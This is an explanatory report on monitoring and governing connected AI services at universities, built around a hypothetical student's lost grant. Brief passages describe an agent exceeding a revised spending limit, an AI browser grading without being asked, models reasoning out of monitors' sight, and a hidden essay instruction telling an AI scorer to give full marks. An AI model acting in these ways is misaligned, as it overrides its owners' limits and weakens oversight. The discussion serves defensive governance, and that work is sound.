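Sydney's rule protects better against anchoring, because the marker reaches a judgement before seeing any suggestion. Melbourne's relies more on the quality of the review, which tends to suffer when marking piles up. But Sydney gives up any help AI could offer with marking, and it can't easily detect a marker who privately asks a chatbot for a mark. Melbourne's staff have less reason to hide their use of AI, so the university has a better chance of learning how they use it.

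Poudyal's example would also turn out differently at the two universities. If a feedback tool at Sydney began to propose final grades, staff could not use that feature, regardless of who had approved the tool. At Melbourne, tools already in the university's central software, such as the grading program Gradescope, need no specific approval. If one of them gained an AI grading feature, it might be unclear whether the exemption covered it. This difficulty is known, since the 2024 guidance in the University of Melbourne's *GenAI for Assessment of Student Submissions* lists updates to existing tools among the things that affect its rules.

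Neither set of rules covers how a mark is used after it is awarded. Suppose an AI tool at Sydney gives a practice essay a low mark, which the rules allow because the mark doesn't count towards the grade. If an early-alert model used practice marks, that mark could raise the student's risk score and lead an adviser to suggest fewer courses. The EU's draft guidelines leave a similar gap because they class grades and qualifications as high-risk, but generally not ongoing feedback.

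### Blame without control

All these rules put a person somewhere in the process, and critics argue that this can protect the institution more than the student. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame for a machine's failures. One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to handle a confusing situation at short notice. They then received much of the blame.

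Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies require of them. Green also argues that requiring oversight makes flawed algorithms look acceptable and lets agencies and suppliers blame the human reviewer when something goes wrong. He proposes that before adopting an algorithm, agencies justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. A university committee applying this stricter form of approval would test the lecturers together with the grading service, and approve the service only if the lecturers caught enough of its wrong marks.

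A good reply to the critics is that a student can write to a named lecturer, who can reread the essay and correct the mark. Without a name, a complaint may move from one office to another until the deadline for appeals has passed. Article 27 of the AI Act gives some support to this kind of redress by requiring public bodies to describe their complaint arrangements when they assess a high-risk system before its first use.

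A named reviewer helps only if they can change the result. Nora had four, and each could reopen one decision that looked correct on its own. She needed one person who could see all four offices' records, suspend the grant cut while the integrity case was open, and ask the offices to reconsider. The aid officer could not have done this and had no way of knowing it was necessary, so blaming the officer for signing would be unfair.

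## How can a university monitor the whole system?

System-level monitoring means watching the outcomes and connections of all services together, as well as individual decisions. It would have let somebody follow Nora's case across offices. A university has to build it in roughly the order below, because staff can't trace a case through a service that nobody has listed, and they can't safely pause one agent if it shares an account with three others.

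### A register of services and data flows

Smith argues in *AI has moved into universities' engine room* that most universities have no reliable record of where they use AI. IT manages some systems, the registry manages others, and suppliers add "smart" functions in routine upgrades. This is an opinion piece that isn't based on a survey, but it is consistent with the finding that a quarter of American campus technology officers called their AI governance fragmented. Smith wants a working inventory of where AI is in use, which decisions it shapes, whose data it uses and who is responsible for it.

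Such a register is more useful if each entry also lists the data that a service reads and writes. For Nora's university, part of it might look like this:

| Service | Owner | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-writing detector | Integrity office | Essays | AI score |
| Early-alert model | Student-success office | Marks, attendance, dropped courses | Risk score |
| Advising chatbot | Advising office | Risk score, student's messages | Suggested course changes |
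| Aid system | Aid office | Credits | Grant amount |

The table shows the handoff between the early-alert model and the chatbot, but omits the other two handoffs in Nora's case because people passed on the information. Integrity staff read the AI score and withheld the mark, and an adviser acted on the chatbot's suggestion by changing Nora's credits. The register therefore needs rows for these human steps too.

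A register also omits any tool that nobody reports. The university could compare the register with the list of accounts that can change the student record. This should reveal forgotten scripts, but not a lecturer who pastes essays into a private chatbot.

### A separate identity for each agent

If the chatbot, a timetabling agent and a lecturer's script share one account, the student record may show only that this account dropped Nora's chemistry course at 2:14 pm. Nobody could then tell which program did it or on whose behalf. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each copy of an agent its own lasting identity, linked to a named owner. The log should also record whom the agent was acting for, because one chatbot may serve thousands of students.

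If each agent has its own identity, the university can give it only the permissions it needs. The chatbot could be allowed to ask what Nora's grant would be if she dropped a course, but not to order a recalculation. This would have prevented the version of her case in which the aid system treated a question as an order. Reid and colleagues want services to check authority at every sensitive action, because a check at the start of a task is weak evidence that a request arriving three handoffs later is authorized. They also want permissions to narrow each time one agent delegates work to another.

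According to Reid and colleagues, mature standards already exist for linking agents to accountable people. The university still has to do the tedious work of replacing its old shared accounts. Even then, an identity shows which program acted, not whether the action was right. And if an adviser copies the chatbot's suggestion into the registration system by hand, the record will name only the adviser.

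### Logs that follow one student's case

The four services may each keep a log already, but the detector might identify Nora by a submission number, the chatbot by her email address and the aid system by an aid number. A shared case number lets staff combine the logs into one timeline. Each entry should include the time, the agent's identity and software version, the data it received, what it did and who approved the result.

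Reid and colleagues also recommend recording what each agent inferred from the information it received. In Nora's case, that column makes the problem easy to find:

| Service | Received | Treated it as | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-writing detector | History essay | Probably AI-written | High AI score |
| Early-alert model | No mark for the essay | Work not submitted | Risk score of 70 |
| Advising chatbot | Risk score of 70 | Too many courses | Suggestion of a lighter load |
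| Aid system | 11 credits | Part-time study | Grant cut |

A log that held only the results would not show that the early-alert model had confused "no mark" with "work not submitted".

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much detailed logs help in tracing failures. Experts labelled 220 failed runs from three AI agent systems with the component responsible and the step that decided the failure. AI-based methods then searched the logs for both. With full logs of inputs, outputs and the system's setup, the best method that only read logs found the right component in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. With outputs alone, those figures fell to about 54% and 17%. A method that could also rerun the system from a suspect step found the right step in 33.3% of cases.

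These results are a good argument for storing full logs, though universities will be tempted to log only outputs because the student record already holds many of them. The results are also a reason not to trust an automated diagnosis, which was wrong about the exact step in two-thirds of cases even with full logs. The methods also had the correct answer to each task, which a university investigating a disputed mark may not have, and they did worse without it.

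### Why written reasoning is not enough

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. Reid and colleagues consider this written reasoning one of the best tools for understanding an agent's decisions, but point out that it does not always match the strategy the agent follows.

It may also become less informative. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute anticipated. One finding is that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, says that OpenAI's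 GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models in the tests was about six minutes.

The institute still considers monitoring useful. A university should base its logs on what a service received and did, and treat any written reasoning as extra evidence. This makes little difference for services like the aid system, which never wrote any reasoning. It matters more for an advising agent that works through a student's options over twenty steps and records only a recommendation.

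### How logs help to find a cause

A timeline shows the order of events, but an investigator still has to work out which of them mattered. One method is to ask whether Nora would have kept her grant if a single step had gone differently. She would have kept it if the detector had not flagged her essay, if the early-alert model had treated the mark as withheld, or if the aid system had waited for the integrity office. She probably would have kept it if the chatbot had mentioned the 12-credit minimum.

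Any of these four changes would have prevented the harm, so it makes little sense to single out one cause. The logs are still useful, because the university can now choose the change that costs least and protects the most students. A warning about the 12-credit minimum would help both Nora and a student who falls behind with flu.

The same method can appear to show that nothing caused the harm. If a timetabling agent had also advised Nora to drop chemistry, she would have dropped it on either system's advice alone. Removing one system's advice would then change nothing, although she would have kept the course if both had been removed. An investigator therefore has to test combinations of steps as well as single ones.

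Chen and colleagues instead place responsibility at the earliest step where failure became inevitable. If a later component had the job of catching a mistake and missed it, responsibility moves to that component. This rule works well when somebody has assigned the checking, but Nora's university had given nobody the job of comparing grant cuts with open integrity cases. Her loss may have become inevitable only when the deadline for adding a course passed, and no service did anything at that moment.

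The service with the most obvious problem can also be the wrong one to blame. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, disabled one agent in a team and then tried to locate it. Picking the agent whose behaviour had changed most found it 43% of the time. Their own method, which first subtracted the change that earlier agents could explain, found it 77% of the time. They call this result exploratory, but the principle applies to Nora. The aid system made the most damaging change to her record, but it was the one service that had worked exactly as the rules required.

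For harms that no single step decisively caused, Reid and colleagues suggest assigning accountability to particular roles in advance, so that it doesn't depend on finding a culprit. A university could name one person who is responsible for everything that can happen to a student between a misconduct flag and a change in funding. That person would have to give Nora an answer even if every office had followed its rules.

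### Fixed formats for handoffs

A fixed format would replace the ambiguous blank in Nora's record with a required code, such as "not submitted", "awaiting marking" or "withheld during investigation", along with the date and the office that entered it. The early-alert model's software would reject a blank and prompt for the missing code.

The contractor whose Sydney flight left from the wrong airport needed the same remedy. In the improved version that Reid and colleagues describe, the chatbot fills in a form. The booking agent finds the fields for departure airport and class of travel empty, and asks for those details before buying anything. Reid and colleagues also quote GitHub's engineers, who attribute unreliable handoffs to "missing structure, not model capability".

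*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows why a format should require complete messages. The researchers ran teams of AI agents more than 29,000 times and, in about half of the runs, deliberately lost, delayed or damaged a message between agents. Of the 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 20.7% showed no immediate sign. That share rose to 76.2% for failures in which part of a message was missing, because the remaining text still looked like an ordinary message and the next agent carried on.

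Format checks can't catch a false value entered in the right field. If a lecturer enters "not submitted" for an essay that is under investigation, the record is complete but wrong. A second way to get the facts may help. In the same experiment, agents in a flat arrangement completed 53.0% of tasks despite faults, mainly because later agents could still get the evidence another way. Agents in two more rigid arrangements completed about 3%. Switching to the flat arrangement made 19% to 27% of failed runs succeed, while changing the language model did so for less than 5%.

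So the adviser's screen should take the status of Nora's essay directly from the integrity office, instead of showing only a risk score that depends on that status. This would not help if the integrity office's entry were wrong. Zhou and colleagues also found no recovery when the same fault reached every route. They caused the faults on purpose, so their percentages do not show how often handoffs fail in ordinary use.

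### Outcomes by course and student group

Staff can use logs to explain a case they are already looking at. To find cases, the university also has to measure what happens to students, and it should compare groups because an overall average can hide differences between them. Suppose the detector checks 20,000 essays in a year and the integrity office clears 200 flags, equal to 1% of essays. If students writing in a second language wrote 2,000 of those essays and received 60 of the cleared flags, their rate is 3%, compared with about 0.8% for everyone else.

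Other useful measures include courses dropped after a risk warning, successful appeals, and the time students spend under investigation. The university should break these down by course, because a problem may begin with one badly configured assignment. The most valuable measures combine records from different offices. For example, a monthly search for students who lost a course or a grant during an investigation that later cleared them would have identified Nora.

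Searches like this find only combinations that somebody has thought of. Random audits can find others.

### How many cases to audit

If a share *e* of cases is wrong, the chance that *n* random cases include no error is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one, that figure has to be 5% or less:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *e*)

If 1% of cases are wrong, this gives 298.1, so the university must audit 299. A sample of that size would contain about three errors on average. If it contains none, the university can be reasonably confident that the error rate is below 1%, but not that it is zero.

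The formula assumes that auditors recognise every error they see. If they recognise only 70% of errors, they need to check 427 cases to have the same chance of finding one. They also have to follow each case through all the services, because an auditor who sees only the aid officer's screen will approve Nora's grant cut just as the aid officer did.

Random samples can easily miss rare harms. If five of 10,000 students wrongly lose their grants, a random sample of 299 students has only about a 14% chance of including any of them. It would be better to read every case with a serious outcome. If the aid office cuts 80 grants in a term, including those five, and each case takes half an hour to read, reading all 80 takes 40 hours.

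### Control charts for changes over time

Factories have long used control charts to distinguish a real change from ordinary variation. A university could use one to follow how often reviewers override an AI service. The chart has a line at the usual rate and limits on either side, commonly three standard deviations away:

limits = *p* ± 3 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For an average override rate of 10% and 400 cases a week, the standard deviation is 1.5 percentage points, which puts the limits at 5.5% and 14.5%. A week with 40 or 50 overrides is normal. A week with 60 is above the upper limit, and somebody should find out why. A week with 15 is below the lower limit, which may mean that the service has improved or that the reviewers have stopped reading the cases.

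Control charts are slow to reveal moderate changes. If the true override rate rises from 10% to 13%, the observed weekly rate will cross the upper limit in about one week in six. For a small course with 40 cases a week, the lower limit falls below zero, so the observed rate would never cross it even if a reviewer stopped overriding altogether. The university can combine several weeks of data for small courses, but warnings will then come later.

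A chart also can't reveal a problem that was there from the start. If reviewers were already missing half of all errors when the university calculated the 10% average, the same miss rate won't stand out on the chart later.

### Seeded errors, and what exams and airports have learned

The university can estimate what share of errors reviewers catch by placing known mistakes in their queue. English exam boards already do something similar for most on-screen marking. According to Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics* (2016), senior examiners choose some real answers and agree a definitive mark for each. They then add these "seeds" to an examiner's work without telling the examiner when. An examiner whose marks fall outside an agreed tolerance may receive guidance or retraining. Exam boards may also stop examiners from marking until they pass further checks, according to *How GCSE and A Level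 marking works*.

The tolerance is worth copying because it allows for reasonable disagreement, so essays can be seeded as well as sums. The rule that an examiner's mark on a seed never counts towards the student's result is also worth copying, because it means the test cannot harm students. A university that seeds false draft marks needs an equally reliable way to remove them before they reach a gradebook.

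Seeding in England has revealed much inconsistency in marking. Dickens's *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade* reports that nearly half of English literature students did not get the definitive grade on a particular paper, partly because of inconsistent marking and partly because of the design of the tests. Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics an update* found that consistency neither improved nor deteriorated between 2013 and 2017. Years of measurement therefore brought no visible improvement, though consistency might have deteriorated without the checks.

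Airports use a similar technique to test the staff who search X-ray images of bags. The software adds pictures of guns, knives or bombs to some of the images, partly because real threats are rare. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) notes that many countries require this and that airports also use it to identify weak screeners. But some of the pictures look unrealistic, which could make the test less useful. In a university, a draft mark that is 30 points too high might also be too easy to spot. Past mistakes by the university's own services would probably make better tests.

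Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 seeded errors, they detect 70% in the test, but the 95% interval for their true detection rate is about 56% to 81%. The interval would be about 63% to 76% if they caught 140 of 200, and about 40% to 89% for a single reviewer who caught seven of ten. The university can therefore learn something about a whole team from 50 seeded errors, but ten are too few to judge an individual reviewer.

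Seeded errors also show only how reviewers handle the kinds of mistakes the university plants. If it seeded a grant cut like Nora's, even an attentive aid officer would almost certainly approve it. When nearly every reviewer misses a seeded error, the university has reason to change the screen.

### Authority to pause and undo

Finding problems is of little use if staff cannot stop them. Reid and colleagues want reviewers to be able to stop an agent, pause a workflow, withdraw access to software, undo actions that are still provisional, and return to manual work. For each service, the register should name the person who can take these steps and a deputy for weekends.

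A narrow pause is usually better than a broad one. If the university stopped its whole aid system, thousands of students might not get their money, but payments would continue if it stopped only grant cuts. The university also has to deal with the outputs a paused service leaves behind. When the early-alert model stops, Nora's score of 70 remains in her record and other services keep reading it, so every score needs an expiry date.

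Some agents launch others to do part of their work, and the launched agents can keep running after the first agent stops. Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown signal pass down to all of them. As a backup, each should have a time limit.

Provisional actions are the easiest to undo. The aid system could notify Nora of a proposed cut and wait 14 days before changing any payment, and an open integrity case could extend the wait automatically. However, the delay may leave a student who was not entitled to the money with more to repay.

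Once the harm has spread, the correction must be made in every affected service. When the integrity office clears Nora, the software should recalculate her risk score, inform her adviser and reopen the grant decision. Some consequences cannot be reversed, such as a term a student has lost or an email already sent, though the university can apologise for the email.

### Testing the connected services

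To find such problems before they affect students, the university can build a copy of its connected services and fill it with invented students. Staff give one of these students a false misconduct flag and check whether the risk score rises, what the chatbot suggests, how many credits remain and whether the aid system cuts the grant. Then they clear the flag and check whether everything returns to its earlier state. Nora's case suggests that the worst faults appear at this last step, which would be easy to skip.

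One run is not enough, because a chatbot may respond differently each time. If the false flag leads to a lost grant in 5% of runs, there is about a 36% chance that 20 runs will show no harm. A 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once requires 59 runs. The invented students should also differ, since one with 18 credits can drop chemistry without losing anything.

Reid and colleagues suggest introducing other faults, such as an unavailable service, a late reply, a malformed message or two contradictory results. Staff then measure whether the connected services contain the fault, amplify it or recover from it. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that introduces faults and records the agents' activity. If it delays a handoff, the delay appears in the record of that handoff. Because the university already knows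 where the fault is, it can test whether an investigator could find it using the university's logs.

If a university has limited time, it makes sense to start with data that many services share. Yu and colleagues tested teams of agents on questions that required facts from several documents. A factual error in the input shared by all agents lowered accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received the error. The obvious equivalent at a university is an error in the student record.

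A test copy contains only the connections that somebody knew to include, and it can't easily imitate a tired adviser. Reid and colleagues consider testing multi-agent systems an open problem. Agents and their connections change after the test, and repeated runs are expensive, so results from a simplified copy may not hold in real use. Reid and colleagues recommend starting with few agents and limited powers, then adding more as confidence grows.

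### Which controls have evidence behind them

None of the evidence comes from a university that monitors all its AI services together. It varies a great deal between the controls:

| Control | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Register of services | Recommendation only |
| Separate identities for agents | Established standards; recommendation for connected AI services |
| Detailed logs | Tests on 220 failed runs of AI agents |
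| Fixed formats for handoffs | Experiments show the danger of incomplete messages, not the benefit of the remedy |
| Random audits and control charts | Well-understood statistics; no test on connected AI services |
| Seeded errors | Routine use in exams and airports |
| Tests of connected services | Laboratory experiments on teams of AI agents |
| Authority to pause and undo | Recommendation only |

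A recommendation can be sound without a randomised trial to support it. For example, staff clearly can't switch off a service if they don't know who runs it. But the lack of evidence should make a university cautious about promising that monitoring will find harms like Nora's. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the efficacy and limits of many techniques for monitoring AI as "poorly understood".

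### Alerts can tire staff too

Monitoring also produces alerts that staff must check. With 10 services and 20 student groups, the university would have 200 control charts for a single measure. If nothing is wrong, each chart crosses a three-sigma limit by chance in about 0.27% of weeks, so staff can expect a false alarm about every two weeks. With five measures, there would be two or three a week. The real number is likely to be higher, because a single strict marker or confusing exam question can make results vary more than the formula for the limits assumes.

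Two or three false alarms a week would be manageable, but universities tend to add alerts and rarely remove any. Staff, like doctors who receive drug warnings, are more likely to act on a few relevant alerts than on many routine ones. The university should record how often each alert leads someone to act, and delete those that almost never do. Minor changes can wait for a monthly meeting, and an automatic hold on a grant cut needs no alert until somebody has to decide the case.

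### Logs of students' lives

The timeline that could help Nora also contains a false accusation, her private conversations with a chatbot and perhaps her mother's illness. Anyone who can search it can learn more about her than any single office knew before. Students who learn that the university keeps such records may stop telling the chatbot why they need help.

The university can reduce this risk by using case numbers instead of names in the logs and keeping the list that matches them in a separate office. It can also store a reference to a sensitive message instead of the message itself, limit who may use the reference to open the message, and record every search. These steps don't make the logs anonymous, because a timetable and a few dates are often enough to identify a student on a small course.

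Protecting privacy also conflicts with finding causes. Chen and colleagues showed that investigators lose a great deal when logs omit inputs, but inputs often contain the most private details. A reasonable compromise is to keep full inputs until the deadline for appeals passes, then delete the text and keep only codes and outcomes. A university also needs sensitive information, such as disability or first language, to find out whether its detector treats some groups of students worse.

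### Injustices that no average will show

A chart of 10,000 students would never have helped Nora, because her lost grant would have moved the average by only a hundredth of a percentage point. More statistics will not solve this problem.

The parts of the system that could have helped her all deal with individual cases: the hold on grant cuts during an investigation, the full reading of serious outcomes, and a person with authority over all four offices. She could also have helped herself if she had been able to see her own timeline. She would have been more likely than anyone in the student-success office to notice that "work not submitted" was wrong, because she had handed the essay in on time. But this relies on students being confident enough to complain, and some of those whom the services treat worst will not complain.

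### The staff it takes

Universities that already lack reviewers will need to find staff time for these checks. In the earlier staffing example, sorting cases by risk left the ten reviewers with 30 spare hours a week between them, or 300 in a ten-week term. Auditing 299 cases at 15 minutes each would take 75 of those hours, and reading 80 grant cuts would take 40. Preparing 50 seeded errors might take 25, and charts and searches might take another 20, at two hours a week. These tasks total 160 hours, leaving 14 hours a week for illness and deadlines.

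So the checking itself may be affordable. Replacing shared accounts, matching case numbers across suppliers' products and maintaining a test copy will probably cost more. IT staff have to do this alongside their other work, and the savings from an AI service rarely go to the people who have to monitor it. A university with little money could start with one route, such as the one from a misconduct flag to a grant, and leave its other services unconnected until it can afford to monitor them.

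## What lies outside the university's control?

Logs, audits and pauses work only on services that a university can inspect and stop, but some of the AI that affects its students belongs to other people. Reid and colleagues divide systems of agents into three settings, according to how much common authority covers the agents.

### Three settings

In the first setting, one organisation governs every agent. Nora's detector, early-alert model, chatbot and aid system belong here, because her university decides what each may do and can switch it off. This is true even if a supplier runs one of them. Reid and colleagues treat an organisation and its supplier as jointly deploying one agent.

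Several organisations can put agents into a shared environment and agree on rules. Reid and colleagues give the example of a buyer's agent that negotiates for server hardware in an online marketplace. The agent checks its $20,000 spending limit only once, at the start. A few days later its owner cuts the limit to $10,000, but the agent still closes a deal for more than that. Because another organisation has accepted the order, the owner can't simply cancel it and has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

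In the third case, there is no common authority. If an applicant's personal agent writes to the admissions chatbot, the university may not know whose agent it is, or even that it is an agent. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to treat all such contacts as untrusted.

| Setting | University example | Who can set limits |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | The university's chatbot and early-alert model | The university, with its suppliers |
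| Several organisations share rules | A purchasing agent in an online marketplace | Each organisation for its own agent, and the marketplace for dealings between them |
| No common authority | An applicant's agent that contacts the admissions chatbot | The university for its own chatbot only |

Services are easy to misclassify. Reid and colleagues warn that a system built for human users no longer belongs in the first setting once a customer or supplier uses an agent, because it then includes an agent that the organisation doesn't control. If a student uses an agent, the service is in the second setting if the student has accepted the university's terms and can be relied on to follow them, and in the third otherwise. A code of conduct that bans agents therefore changes little unless the university can tell who is breaking it.

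Reid and colleagues also write that an organisation enters a setting through its own decisions about deployment. That describes a company joining a marketplace better than it describes a university. A student's new browser can move the university's chatbot into the third setting even if the chatbot hasn't changed since the committee approved it.

### Suppliers' changes and logs

Even in the first setting, a university may have authority over a service without being able to inspect it. If the chatbot's model runs on a supplier's servers, the university gets only the logs the supplier provides. Nora's adviser may be unable to find out which version of the model suggested a lighter load.

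The supplier also decides when the model changes. Watkins (2026), in *Our Course Materials Have a New Audience*, estimates that a notable AI model was released or updated every three to four days in 2026. That figure covers many developers, so any one service changes far less often. But a university can renew its approval after an update only if it knows the update happened.

One supplier's decisions can affect many universities. Half of all students in North America use Instructure's Canvas, according to the James G. Martin Center's *Agentic AI Comes for Teaching* (2026). In 2026 Instructure added an assistant called IgniteAI Agent. On EdTech's *Instructure Releases the IgniteAI Agent* reports that it was free to American customers until June 30 and a paid extra afterwards. Instructure decided what the agent would do, though universities could choose whether to pay for it.

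Instructure's *What IgniteAI Agent Can't Do* rules out grading student work and changing marks in the gradebook. But the same page says the company is considering other IgniteAI features to support grading, and it lists some tasks that the agent cannot do yet. The James G. Martin Center already includes grading among the tasks that professors can delegate to IgniteAI. This conflicts with Instructure's description unless the Center is including other products with the IgniteAI name. A university that relies on such a limit should have it written into the contract.

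Changing suppliers is difficult, because 92% of the officers in Flaherty and Custer's survey said the learning platform was still the hub of digital learning. Only 18% listed dependence on a supplier as a top risk up to 2030. A university could instead run an open-source model on its own computers, decide when to update it and keep all the logs. But 6% of officers said their institution was building AI from such models, and 76% said it had not considered doing so. Lack of staff is probably one reason, since 73% said a shortage of IT staff was a barrier to their digital plans.

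### Students' own agents

An AI browser can open pages, click and type for its user. In *The time to reckon with AI agents in digital learning spaces*, Mills describes trying one, Perplexity's Comet, in a free Canvas account that held no student data. It immediately started completing quizzes.

Einstein, a tool from the start-up Companion AI, offered to log into Canvas and do a student's classwork, as 404 Media's *What's the Point of School When AI Can Do Your Homework* reported. Its founder, Advait Paliwal, took the website down soon after its launch in February 2026. According to the UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in Wind Part 272* (2026), which reposts part of an Inside Higher Ed story, Paliwal had received a cease-and-desist letter from Instructure. Times Higher Education's *Strange case of ‘Einstein AI’ spotlights chatbot concerns* instead mentions an order from the company that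 licenses the Einstein name. Both accounts may be true, but a trademark complaint won't stop a similar tool with a different name.

Students don't need a special tool anyway. *智能体成“逃课神器”？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, relays a New York Times report from August that some American students were handing whole online courses to agents. In the spring survey, 24% of campus technology officers agreed that AI browsers had become a serious problem for academic integrity at their institution, and 26% said the same about privacy or safety. Officers can only report what they know about, so the 24% figure may be too low.

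Instructure's response has been limited. In *Block AI Agents from Logging in to Canvas*, a user of its forum asked it to block every agent that a university's administrators had not approved. Renee Carney of Instructure replied that some programs connect through access tokens, which universities can already stop students from creating. For agents that work inside a browser where the student has logged in, she recommended using lockdown browsers for important exams and setting assignments in which AI is a less effective shortcut.

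Makers of other platforms have the same difficulty. Anthology's *Responding to the Threat of AI Agents in Pedagogy*, written for Blackboard users, explains that an agent with a student's login appears as that student, and that platform companies cannot detect it on their own. Carleton University's *November Spotlight on AI in Teaching and Learning* says that such activity in learning platforms cannot be detected or technically blocked. Agents could identify themselves, but AI companies have declined to require this, according to *Six Words and a Login*, an AI-assisted essay that summarises the Times report. Perplexity reportedly argued that identification would endanger students' privacy and security.

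Besides enabling cheating, these agents produce data that the university's own services use. Suppose a depressed student stops studying while an agent keeps opening course pages and submitting quizzes. The early-alert model classifies this activity as normal, so nobody contacts the student. Yun_Moh_at_RTC, in *Block AI Agents from Logging in on Behalf of Students*, also warns of fraud, in which criminals could enrol invented students and have agents submit their assignments. An aid system that checks only credits and activity might then pay the criminals.

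Lecturers' browsers can also act outside the university's control. The University of Missouri System's *AI Agents* mentions a second-hand report that the AI browser Comet logged into Canvas and started grading and writing feedback without being asked. An approval gate in the university's grading service would not have applied, because the browser was using a person's access.

Text from outside can carry instructions too. An applicant's essay could include a hidden instruction to the AI scorer to give full marks. Reid and colleagues cite a count of 506 attempts to plant instructions within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but the count doesn't show how many worked. The university can do a good deal about this by itself by stripping hidden text from documents and making sure that any agent that reads them has no permission to change records.

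### One model at many universities

An essay scorer that many universities buy may be more accurate than their own readers and still leave some applicants worse off. Suppose 10,000 strong applicants each apply to five universities. If each university's readers wrongly reject 20% of them, and their mistakes are unrelated, the readers make 10,000 wrong rejections in total, but only about three applicants are rejected by all five universities. If all five instead use one model that wrongly rejects 10%, the number of wrong rejections falls to 5,000, but the same 1,000 people receive all of them and get no offers.

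Real readers share some tastes, so more than three applicants would be unlucky at all five universities under the first arrangement, but the difference between the arrangements would still be large. An applicant can recover from one university's mistake by going to another, which is partly why applicants apply to five.

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that the institutions can lose as well. In their model, two employers each hire one person, one after the other. Each can use its own imperfect judgement or a somewhat more accurate shared algorithm. Suppose both use the algorithm, and it wrongly ranks a brilliant candidate tenth. The first employer hires the top candidate on the list, and the second hires the next. If the second had used its own judgement, it would have had a separate chance to notice the brilliant candidate.

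Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, for each of two employers, using the same algorithm can be the best choice whatever the other does, even though the two would hire better people on average if both relied on their own judgement. This holds only if the algorithm's advantage is small enough, since a nearly perfect algorithm would be better for both. Universities also admit thousands of people and rarely decide on one score, so the proof gives them reason to check for this effect but doesn't show that they suffer from it.

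In their study of correlated errors, Kim and colleagues also tested models on résumés and simulated hiring, and the results reflected the theory's predictions. These results support the concern about shared errors, but they come from a simulation of employers. They also suggest that universities cannot avoid the problem just by choosing different suppliers. A scorer like Virginia Tech's, which learned from that university's own past applicants, may be less exposed to it.

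### What universities can do together

An admissions office has only its own decisions, so it cannot discover by itself that the same people are being rejected everywhere. Universities can, however, cooperate on technology. In Flaherty and Custer's survey, 65% of officers reported doing or planning collaborative purchasing with other institutions, 41% joint negotiations or partnerships with vendors, and 36% joint cybersecurity work. These figures cover technology in general, so they show that universities could bargain together over AI, but not how many do.

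Universities could start with their contracts. If they buy together, they could demand 30 days' notice before a supplier changes a model, the right to keep the old version until exams are over, and logs that include the universities' own case numbers. Buying together would help because a supplier can easily refuse one college, but it would be risky to refuse a whole state.

California's community colleges have started to act together. California Virtual Campus' *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) reports that its leaders urged Instructure's executives to build tools that detect and block agents, and to be open about the company's technical plans. The colleges' central office was also piloting network restrictions and stricter logins with security companies. Foothill College, one of the colleges, asked its district to join a request for Canvas to block automated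 activity. The white paper does not yet report results from these efforts.

EDUCAUSE offers a more modest form of cooperation through its Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit, a standard questionnaire for suppliers that includes questions about AI. This saves each university from writing its own, but the answers come from the supplier and describe the product only as it was when the supplier gave them.

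Shared testing could reveal harms that are too rare for one university to find. One university's audit of 299 cases would probably miss the five wrongly cut grants in the earlier example. If 20 universities had the same fault at the same rate and each audited 299 cases, the combined sample of 5,980 would have a 95% chance of including at least one wrongly cut grant. The universities would first have to agree on definitions, since one may record a grant as "withheld" where another would record it as "incomplete". Reid and colleagues also recommend a shared test environment in which organisations try out their agents together.

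Shared incident reports would cost less. If Nora's university told others that its early-alert model treats a withheld mark as missing work, every university with the same model could check its own settings that week. But universities have a reason to stay silent, because the report would reveal that students had lost money. Reid and colleagues therefore propose making such reports compulsory under the shared agreement. Universities would probably report more honestly if the reports were kept confidential among the members.

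Some problems need a body that can demand data. To find applicants whom one model had rejected everywhere, somebody would have to link decisions from many universities. An education regulator could do this, much as Ofqual measures marking consistency across exam boards in England. However, the linked records would be sensitive, and the regulator may have no power over the company that makes a student's browser.

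### Refusing connections

A university can address much of this more simply by refusing every connection it cannot inspect, which keeps most of its services in the first setting. Reid and colleagues describe a version of this approach in which an organisation gives its agents narrow tasks, few tools and a fixed list of services they may contact. A university could ban student access tokens, turn off supplier features it has not tested, and have its chatbot answer only from approved pages. None of this requires another university's agreement or a regulator.

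The university should refuse any connection that could change a grade, a registration or a grant. It controls those connections, and a few minutes of extra typing do far less harm than a wrong record. Typing information in by hand is still a handoff, though, and the university must log it. A tightly limited chatbot is also less useful, since it can explain how to resolve a timetable clash but can't make the change itself.

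The policy does much less about a student's browser. The university has to let students log in, and it often can't tell whether a student or an agent is using the login. It could bring exams back into supervised rooms, but California Virtual Campus warns that this would most harm working adults, students with disabilities and people who depend on fully online courses. *Six Words and a Login* cites an analysis of federal data showing that 26.5% of American students studied entirely at a distance in autumn 2024. Many of them could not easily travel to an exam room. A ban on all agents could also deprive blind students of a tool that helps them use badly designed course pages.
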